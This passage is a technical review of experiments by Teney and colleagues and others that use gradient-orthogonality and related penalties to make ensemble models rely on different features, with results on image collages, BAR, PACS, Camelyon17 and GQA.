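| Vehicle | 50.4% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

This is the strongest evidence that an orthogonality penalty of any form has produced semantically different features from raw pixels. Teney and colleagues randomised the tiles directly, so the result doesn't depend on gradients. Three of the four models do little better than chance on every tile but their own. The vehicle model is less specialised, since it scores almost as well on clothing as on vehicles. Its accuracy of 59.6% is low but too high to be luck, since the best of 32 guessing models would typically score about 51% on test sets of this size.

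The collages are a favourable case for the penalty because each feature has its own pixels, so models that use different tiles have orthogonal gradients. Even so, more of the models relied on the digit or the clothing than on the other two tiles.

### Models that each use a few pixels

In the follow-up paper, Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with both forms of the penalty and added the on-manifold loss, which discourages responses to unnatural changes. They again report the best model for each test set.

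| Follow-up paper | Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one tile predictive | – | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| Standard training | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 99.7% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Dot product | 8 | 99.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
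| Dot product | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and manifold loss (PCA) | 8 | 97.3% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Squared cosine and manifold loss (autoencoder) | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |

With eight models, the squared cosine alone barely helped. It averaged 63.0%, slightly below the 64.1% that Teney and colleagues got by hiding random pixels from each model during training, a common technique called dropout.

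Maps of the input gradients suggest why. Under standard training, all the models responded to the same small part of the collage. With the penalty alone, their gradients differed, but each model relied on only one or a few pixels. Teney and colleagues describe these as trivial solutions, similar to adversarial examples, and report that they had to train far more than 32 models before any used features outside the digit.

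A few pixels are enough to tell a 0 from a 1 because a 0 has a hole in the middle, where a 1 has a stroke. The digit's tile contains 64 pixels, so up to 64 models could each respond to a different pixel there and have exactly orthogonal gradients. But some of these pixels, such as those near the edge, predict the label poorly, so a large enough collection of models will use up the good ones. Further models may then predict better by using another tile.

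This also helps explain why even 1,024 models gave only modest results. The collages have 256 inputs, so at most 256 gradients can be exactly orthogonal. But the average squared cosine over all pairs of 1,024 gradients can be as low as 0.003, so the penalty constrains the models only weakly even when there are four times as many models as inputs.

The accuracies are firmer evidence than the maps, because the maps come from one random test image and gradients can highlight pixels that a model does not use for that image. With eight models and the squared cosine, even the best model for each of the other three tiles had an accuracy close to chance, so all eight models depended on the digit. The two-pixel example predicts this failure, which occurred here in networks trained by gradient descent without any attempt to deceive.

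The first paper showed gradient maps in which each model focused on a different region. However, Teney and colleagues trained the models for those maps on images reduced by a factor of 16 instead of 4. That would leave only four pixels in each tile, too few to tell reliance on a region from reliance on an isolated pixel.

Adding the manifold loss raised the average for eight models from 63.0% to 76.2% with an autoencoder, and to 72.3% with PCA. Most of the difference between the autoencoder and PCA comes from house numbers. Teney and colleagues take the autoencoder's advantage as a sign that the data lie on a curved manifold.

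Fine-tuning then raised the average to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% from training on each tile separately. The largest gain was on clothing, from 61.1% to 81.4%. The penalised model had apparently found the clothing but used it poorly. Fine-tuning switches off both extra losses, but only switching off the orthogonality penalty significantly changed accuracy. The penalty therefore helps models find separate features but then prevents them from using those features fully.

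### Two results for the same penalty

With eight models, the dot-product penalty averaged 73.7% in the first paper and 64.2% in the follow-up. Teney and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Random variation is unlikely to explain it. The largest gap is on house numbers, where the score fell from 82.1% to 53.5%, a drop of nearly five times the standard deviation in the first paper.

The experiments differed in several ways:

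| | First paper | Follow-up paper |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the images | Keeps one pixel in each block (nearest neighbour) | Blends neighbouring pixels (bilinear) |
| Other processing | None reported | Adjusts local contrast and adds faint noise to nearly black pixels |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 16 units each | One, with 8 units |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Training steps | 13,000 | 10,000 |

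The new image processing is the most likely cause. House numbers account for three quarters of the total gap across the four tests. Teney and colleagues report that blending pixels compressed the brightness range unevenly, mostly in the house numbers and vehicles, and that they adjusted the contrast to compensate. They blended pixels because smoother images better fit the assumption that the data lie on a manifold.

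The house numbers were still readable after the processing, however. When only the house-number tile predicted the label, networks scored 92.4% in the follow-up and 89.7% in the first paper. If the processing is responsible, it must have changed which tiles the networks use when several predict the label, perhaps by making the digit even easier to use in many slightly different ways. The smaller network may also have contributed. Training each network on each version of the images would separate the two explanations.

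The two papers agree when many models are used. The dot-product penalty averaged 78.5% with 96 models in the first paper and 79.2% with 128 in the follow-up. Both therefore support the claim that the penalty can find all four tiles, but they differ on how many models it needs.

The difference still affects how much of the improvement to credit to the manifold loss. In the follow-up, eight models with the squared cosine and the manifold loss beat eight with the dot product alone by 12 points, but they beat the first paper's dot-product result by only 2.5 points. Neither comparison isolates the manifold loss, because the form of the penalty also changes, and the second comparison also mixes different images and networks. Comparing the squared cosine with and without the manifold loss is cleaner, and shows a large gain of 13.2 points. But the gain over the older method may depend on details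 as small as how the images were shrunk.

### Test images in the manifold

The other problem is that, for the manifold loss, Teney and colleagues fitted the manifold to the training and test images together, and only the test images show that the tiles can vary separately.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose one number describes each tile, equal to 1 or −1 depending on the tile's class, plus independent variation within the class with variance 0.25. One direction raises one tile's number and lowers another's by the same amount. In the training images, the two tiles always have the same class, so the class values cancel and the variance along this direction is 0.25. With the dataset sizes of the first paper, test images make up 44% of the combined set, and the variance rises to 0.69. Along the direction that raises all four numbers equally, the variance falls from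 4.25 to 2.92.

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so adding the test images makes it more likely to keep directions that separate the tiles. For a model that uses only one tile, with gradient $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the manifold loss is 0.75 if PCA keeps only the shared direction and 0 if it keeps all four.

The actual effect may be smaller. Pictures of trucks and coats vary in many ways, and Teney and colleagues kept 24 directions instead of one, so the training images alone might have given a similar manifold. The test images alone were also not enough for models to learn the other tiles. Models trained with the manifold loss but without the orthogonality penalty were about as accurate as those from standard training.

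The follow-up paper does not test a manifold fitted only to the training images, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A fairer test would also try a manifold fitted to a separate set of unlabelled collages, whose tiles vary independently and whose pictures appear in none of the test sets. This would represent a user who has many varied photographs but none from the place where the model will be used.

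## Applying the penalty to learned features

On the pixel collages, models could satisfy an orthogonality penalty by each using a different pixel of the same digit. One possible remedy is to give every model the same learned features and compare the models' gradients with respect to those features instead of pixels. The early layers of a trained image network compute these features from pixels. The features are numbers that depend on patterns such as edges, textures and parts of objects.

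### Gradients with respect to features

Teney and colleagues write each model as a shared feature extractor $\phi$ followed by its own small classifier $g_i$:

$$F_i(x) = g_i(h), \qquad h = \phi(x)$$

The penalty then uses the feature gradient, which is the input gradient of $g_i$ and has one entry for each number in $h$. Ideally, each of those numbers would represent something a person could name, like the blueness and outline scores in the first linear example.

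Teney and colleagues chose where to end the extractor mainly to save computation, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. It is also likely to produce better features. A ResNet-50 typically reduces a photograph's 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features. This raises the typical cosine between two random directions from 0.0026 to 0.022, so the penalty has slightly more to reduce. An extractor trained on natural photographs should also have more directions that correspond to visible patterns and fewer that correspond to a single pixel.

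The ResNet computes each of its 2,048 features by averaging one channel, the output of a learned pattern detector, over all image positions. The gradient with respect to these features therefore has one entry per channel, with no separate entries for different positions.

With these features, Teney and colleagues found that the penalty worked clearly better when they multiplied each gradient entry by the feature's own value. For two classifiers, the dot product becomes

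$$\sum_c h_c^2 \, \frac{\partial g_1}{\partial h_c} \, \frac{\partial g_2}{\partial h_c}$$

Channels that are inactive in an image drop out of the sum, and rescaling a channel no longer affects the result. For linear classifiers, the average of this sum over the data resembles the covariance-weighted product $a^\top S b$, but without the terms for correlations between channels. Two channels that carry the same signal therefore still count as different features.

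### Why the models share one extractor

Feature gradients from separately trained networks cannot be compared directly, because each network orders its channels arbitrarily. Suppose one network computes the features $(s, t)$ and outputs the first, while another computes $(t, s)$ and outputs the second. Both output $s$ for every image, but their feature gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are orthogonal.

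Teney and colleagues give the same reason for not penalising similar activations. Reordering a network's channels, along with the weights applied to them, changes the activations but not the function. Pixel gradients avoid this problem because every network receives the pixels in the same order. A shared extractor also avoids it because all the classifiers receive the same channels.

### Frozen and jointly trained extractors

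In their follow-up paper, Teney and colleagues warn that if a shared extractor keeps training alongside the classifiers, it could send redundant features to several channels. The classifiers could then satisfy the penalty without becoming more diverse.

For the photographs of birds against a blue sky, let $s$ be the blueness of the background and $t$ the match to a bird's outline. The extractor begins with $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = t$. The first classifier outputs $h_1$ and the second outputs $h_2$, so their feature gradients are orthogonal and they use different features. If the sky classifier labels every training image correctly but the outline classifier labels only 95% of them correctly, the network can reduce its prediction error by changing the second channel into a copy of the first.

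| Second channel | Accuracy of second model | Squared cosine, feature gradients | Squared cosine, pixel gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the sky | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The table assumes that the outline and the sky score depend on different pixels. After the change, both models output $s$, so they are identical, but the penalty on feature gradients is still zero. The change also lowers the loss, so training creates this redundancy, whereas in the earlier example with two neighbouring pixels it was already in the data.

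The training objective in the first paper allows the extractor's weights to change, but Teney and colleagues kept the extractor frozen in their experiments on photographs. Gillis and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. When they applied an orthogonality penalty to the weights of an intermediate layer instead of the output layer, the classifier after that layer cancelled almost all of the penalty's effect.

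A frozen extractor may already contain many copies of the same feature, even though it cannot create new ones. Teney and colleagues used an extractor with 1,024 features for one benchmark of tissue images, and 13 principal components accounted for about 95% of the features' variance. The features therefore vary little along most directions in this space, so classifiers can have orthogonal gradients there and still make nearly the same predictions.

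Freezing the extractor also limits what the classifiers can use. If it gives two photographs identical features, every classifier built on it must give them identical outputs. An extractor trained on the bird photographs might never have learned the outline because the sky was enough to predict the label, and no penalty on the classifiers could recover it. An extractor trained on a broader collection is more likely to represent the outline, though not necessarily in its own channel. Feature coordinates are as arbitrary as those of any other input, so an outline spread over many channels could share some of them with the sky.

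### Different weights, similar predictions

Classifiers trained on the same frozen extractor often end up alike because they share features, labels and an objective, and differ only in their starting weights. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) notes that ordinary training can lead them to similar decision functions even when their weights differ.

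Gillis and colleagues tested whether a squared-cosine penalty fixes this. They trained 32 linear classifiers on frozen features from a small image network. A linear classifier's feature gradients are its weights, so they joined each classifier's weights into one vector and applied the penalty to those vectors. The average absolute cosine between classifiers fell from 0.96 to 0.02.

The predictions differed much less. The variance of the predicted probabilities across the classifiers was 0.00005 on familiar images, compared with 0.0221 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Gillis and colleagues then replaced the weight penalty with one on the covariance between the classifiers' internal activations across the data. This raised the variance to 0.0093 without reducing accuracy.

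The weight penalty may have a small effect because the features hardly vary in some directions. Another possible reason is that adding the same vector to a classifier's weights for every class leaves its probabilities unchanged. Adding a large vector to each classifier in this way, with the vectors unrelated to each other, would make the classifiers' weights nearly orthogonal without changing any prediction.

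The covariance penalty measures responses to real variation in the data, so it comes closer to what a researcher wants, but it still does not identify which features the networks use. Separately trained networks had the most varied predictions here, yet on the collages such networks all relied on the digit.

### Activities in new places

BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) is a set of photographs of six activities, each shown in one kind of place in training and another in testing. For example, the training images show climbers on rock, and the test images show them on ice. The goal is a model that relies more on the person than on the background.

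Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features with the dot-product penalty. They compared these classifiers with 64 trained normally and with collections trained using other penalties.

| Training | Average model | Ensemble | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Penalty on the size of the outputs | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
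| Dot product of gradients | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The best model improved by 2.2 points, but two penalties that don't compare models did almost as well, and the difference of 0.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Teney and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using the test set, so the comparison is fair, but a user without labelled test images should expect lower scores.

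If the penalty had made some models use the person and others the background, their accuracies should have spread out. The best model was 2.9 points above the average without the penalty and 2.7 points above with it. The whole collection improved by about the same amount, which looks more like a general benefit of regularisation than different models using different features.

The penalised ensemble scored about a point higher than the next best, so its models may have made more varied errors. No test replaced the background while keeping the person, or the reverse, so we can't tell from the scores whether any given model used the person or the background.

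### Pictures in a new style

PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models are trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Teney and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the three training styles, then froze it and trained 64 classifiers on its features.

To check that oracle selection had not picked a model that scored well by chance, they took the model that scored best on art paintings and tested it on detecting horses and people in VLCS, another image dataset. The last column gives the AUC averaged over those two classes.

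| Training | Average model, art | Best model, art | Same best model, VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Penalty on squared gradient length | 85.1% | 85.8% | 74.1% |
| Penalty on absolute gradient entries | 84.7% | 86.1% | 76.3% |
| Dot product of gradients | 85.1% | 86.8% | 79.7% |

The gain on art is only 1.1 points. The best model's average accuracy across all four styles rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on photographs did not improve, but the baseline there was already 96.2%.

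The VLCS result is stronger evidence for comparing gradients between models, because none of the single-model penalties came close to it. It also makes it less likely that the model simply overfit to the art paintings. But Teney and colleagues report no standard deviation for this result, which also depends on which model happened to score best on art. Relying more on shape could explain the better transfer, but so could relying on a more reliable texture.

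### Tissue from new hospitals

The tissue images mentioned above come from WILDS-Camelyon17, a benchmark in which models classify microscope images as tumour or normal and are tested on images from hospitals not in the training set. Its creators trained the same network design with ten random seeds and found that accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze one of these networks and trained 12 linear classifiers on its features using the squared-cosine penalty.

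The best classifier's accuracy at the test hospitals rose from 68.4% to 74.6%. Projecting the gradients onto the principal components of the features before comparing them raised it to 81.6%. Fine-tuning and combining models raised it to 82.5%. The large gain from projection suggests that the classifiers had previously lowered the penalty largely by making their gradients differ in directions that hardly matter for real images.

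These figures come from the first of the ten networks. When Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with all ten, the first had the largest gain both from the penalty alone and from the penalty with projection.

| Training | First extractor | Average of ten | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 68.4% | 70.8% | 60.2% to 78.5% |
| Change with the penalty | +6.2 | +2.6 | −1.5 to +6.2 |
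| Change with penalty and projection | +13.2 | +6.0 | +0.1 to +13.2 |
| Change after fine-tuning and combining | +14.1 | +6.8 | +0.9 to +15.1 |

The average gain of 6.0 points with projection is still substantial, but the choice of extractor mattered more. Three of the ten extractors gave at least 78.0% with a standard classifier, more than the first extractor reached with the penalty alone. The weakest stayed at 63.7% even after every step, perhaps because its features lacked something needed for the new hospitals.

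Using an oracle to choose the best of 12 standard classifiers gains almost nothing, because standard training of a linear classifier on fixed features leads to almost the same solution every time. The penalty produced some classifiers that were better than the baseline and some that were worse. Classifiers scattered at random around the standard solution would also include some better ones, so comparing them with the penalty's classifiers would show how much the direction of the spread matters.

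The classifiers behaved differently in new settings. The one that did best at the validation hospitals was usually not the one that did best at the test hospitals, and accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not predict performance at either group. One would expect this if the classifiers used different features, such as stain colour and the shape of cell nuclei, but no experiment varied either feature separately.

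However, choosing a good classifier may not require many labels. When Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.999 with their accuracy on the test set.

### Questions about photographs

GQA is a dataset of questions about photographs, such as whether a man is wearing glasses. Teney and colleagues used the yes/no questions and gave their models 2,048 frozen image features, averaged over the objects in each photograph. They trained three models at a time and compared their saliency maps, which score each object by its importance to the answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between two models' maps and the accuracy of the best model. The last column covers a test set of questions with unusual answers.

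| Training | Correlation of maps | Accuracy | Accuracy, unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Squared cosine | 0.57 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Squared cosine and manifold constraint | 0.59 | 68.7% | 72.5% |

The penalty made the maps less alike but hardly changed accuracy. Adding the manifold constraint raised accuracy on unusual answers by 5.4 points but made the maps slightly more alike, so greater variety in the maps alone does not explain the improvement. With 16 models, accuracy on unusual answers was 67.3% with standard training, 69.6% with the penalty, and 71.5% with both the penalty and the constraint.

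The maps are also not an independent test, because Teney and colleagues score each object by multiplying its features by the model's feature gradient, the quantity that the penalty pushes apart. Even so, a correlation of 0.57 means that the models ranked the objects in broadly similar ways.

In one of the paper's examples, three models are asked whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. They highlight different parts of the photograph, but all three wrongly answer yes. They may have used different visual cues or relied on the same pattern in the wording of the question. The penalty would not have prevented the latter because it applied only to the image features.

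The accuracy gains did not extend to the full dataset, which includes questions with answers other than yes or no. Three standard models reached 35.6% on unusual answers, while collections of three models trained with the penalty, with or without the manifold constraint, reached 33.8% to 35.2%.

### Collages with frozen features

Of these benchmarks, only the collages of four small images test each named feature separately. In an appendix, Teney and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They used the dot product of the gradients because it worked better than the cosine, but they say they do not know why it did.

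Standard training again produced models that used only the digit. Its best models averaged 62.6% over the four tests, and one collection trained with the penalty alone averaged 66.3%. With a manifold loss fitted to the ResNet features, one collection averaged 85.8%. That average is well above the 68.75% limit for a single model, so at least two models in the collection must have relied on the tiles differently.

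This is the clearest evidence that a penalty on learned features can separate features a person could name. But the result required the manifold loss, and the features were unusually well suited to the task. Teney and colleagues took them from an intermediate layer that keeps an 8 × 8 grid of positions, with 128 channels at each. Each tile covers its own quarter of the grid, so models that use different tiles still have mostly separate inputs, as they did with pixels. In BAR, PACS and GQA, averaging over positions or objects removed this separation.

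The grid also has 8,192 numbers, compared with 256 pixels in the shrunken collages. The success therefore cannot come from having fewer dimensions.

Moving from pixels to features raised the scores, but it also made the task easier. When only one tile predicts the label, models average 95.1% with ResNet features and 85.5% with pixels. The best result above is 9.3 points below the 95.1% limit for features. With pixels, eight models trained with the squared cosine and the manifold loss averaged 76.2%, also 9.3 points below their limit. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in image size, classifier and form of the penalty, but it gives little reason to think the penalty works better on features.

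Teney and colleagues also tried pixel gradients and gradients at intermediate layers while developing their first method, but give no figures for that comparison.

### A pixel penalty and changes to the features

*Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) compared a pixel-gradient penalty with a method that acts on learned features. The penalty added up the signed cosines between three networks' loss gradients. The other method, a form of dropout applied to features, divided the range of activation strengths into intervals and made each network more likely to keep features from a different interval.

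They then measured how far apart the networks' average activations were in the last hidden layer, relative to how much the activations varied within each network. On 2,000 small photographs, the pixel penalty alone did not increase this score over ordinary training. Dropout increased it substantially, and combining dropout with the penalty increased it further.

This fits the other evidence that models can have different pixel gradients without learning different high-level features. But the score favours dropout, because dropout directly assigns different activation strengths to the networks. Doubling every activation in one network and halving the weights applied to them would also change the score, without changing any prediction. Huang and colleagues also show that, for one photograph of a meatloaf, dropout moved the networks' saliency maps further apart, but all three maps still highlighted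 the meatloaf.

### Removing the directions used by earlier networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested a different constraint on data with named features. Each image in the dataset, which came from Shah and colleagues, pairs a digit with a vehicle, and either half predicts the label. After training a small network, Yunis found the three input directions that each layer's weights amplified most and prevented the next network from using them. Each later round added three more directions to those already blocked.

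In the first layer, the penalty also constrains the pixel gradient. If this layer computes $Wx$, the network's input gradient is $W^\top$ times another vector. If $W$ maps a direction to zero, the gradient is therefore orthogonal to that direction at every image. A network cannot avoid this constraint by flattening its response only near the training data.

To see which half of the image each network relied on, Yunis replaced one half of every test image with a picture from the other class. In early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of the images, while swapping the vehicles changed almost nothing. In later rounds, the error from swapped digits fell below 50% and the error from swapped vehicles rose above 60%, which shows that the networks had moved from relying mainly on the digits to relying mainly on the vehicles.

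The networks first exhausted other ways of recognising the digit. In the middle rounds, the first layer responded to finer and finer details of the digit's strokes, much as the penalised models on the collages used one pixel of the digit after another. The later networks also made more errors on ordinary test images because they had lost the easiest cue.

The result depended on treating each layer's weights as a matrix. When Yunis flattened them into one long vector and required orthogonality there, the networks did not learn to make significant use of the vehicles. Yunis suggests that orthogonality is too easy to satisfy in so many dimensions.

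The successful version did not carry over to larger networks either. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear classifier on their combined features to recognise 100 classes in another dataset. Accuracy was 30.4% with features from networks trained with the constraint and 29.8% with features from ordinary networks with different random starts. The constrained networks' internal activations were also about as similar to each other as those of the ordinary networks. Yunis concludes that the constrained networks had probably learned the same features in a different order.

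To avoid this, Yunis penalised a measure of similarity that ignores the order of the channels, called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' activations, with a row for each image and each column's average set to zero. In its standard form,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is high when the two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. For the networks with features $(s, t)$ and $(t, s)$, it is 1, so the penalty would recognise them as the same.

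With this penalty, accuracy on the new classes rose to 35.7%. The ensemble must have contained more information useful for the new task, but the test does not show which features supplied it or whether a person would recognise them.

The same penalty did not help small language models. On text from a different source, the ensemble's prediction error was 7.69, compared with 7.68 for models that differed only in their random initialization. The penalty made the models' activations less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed about as similar as before. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models satisfied the penalty by changing how they represented the text, without changing their predictions much.
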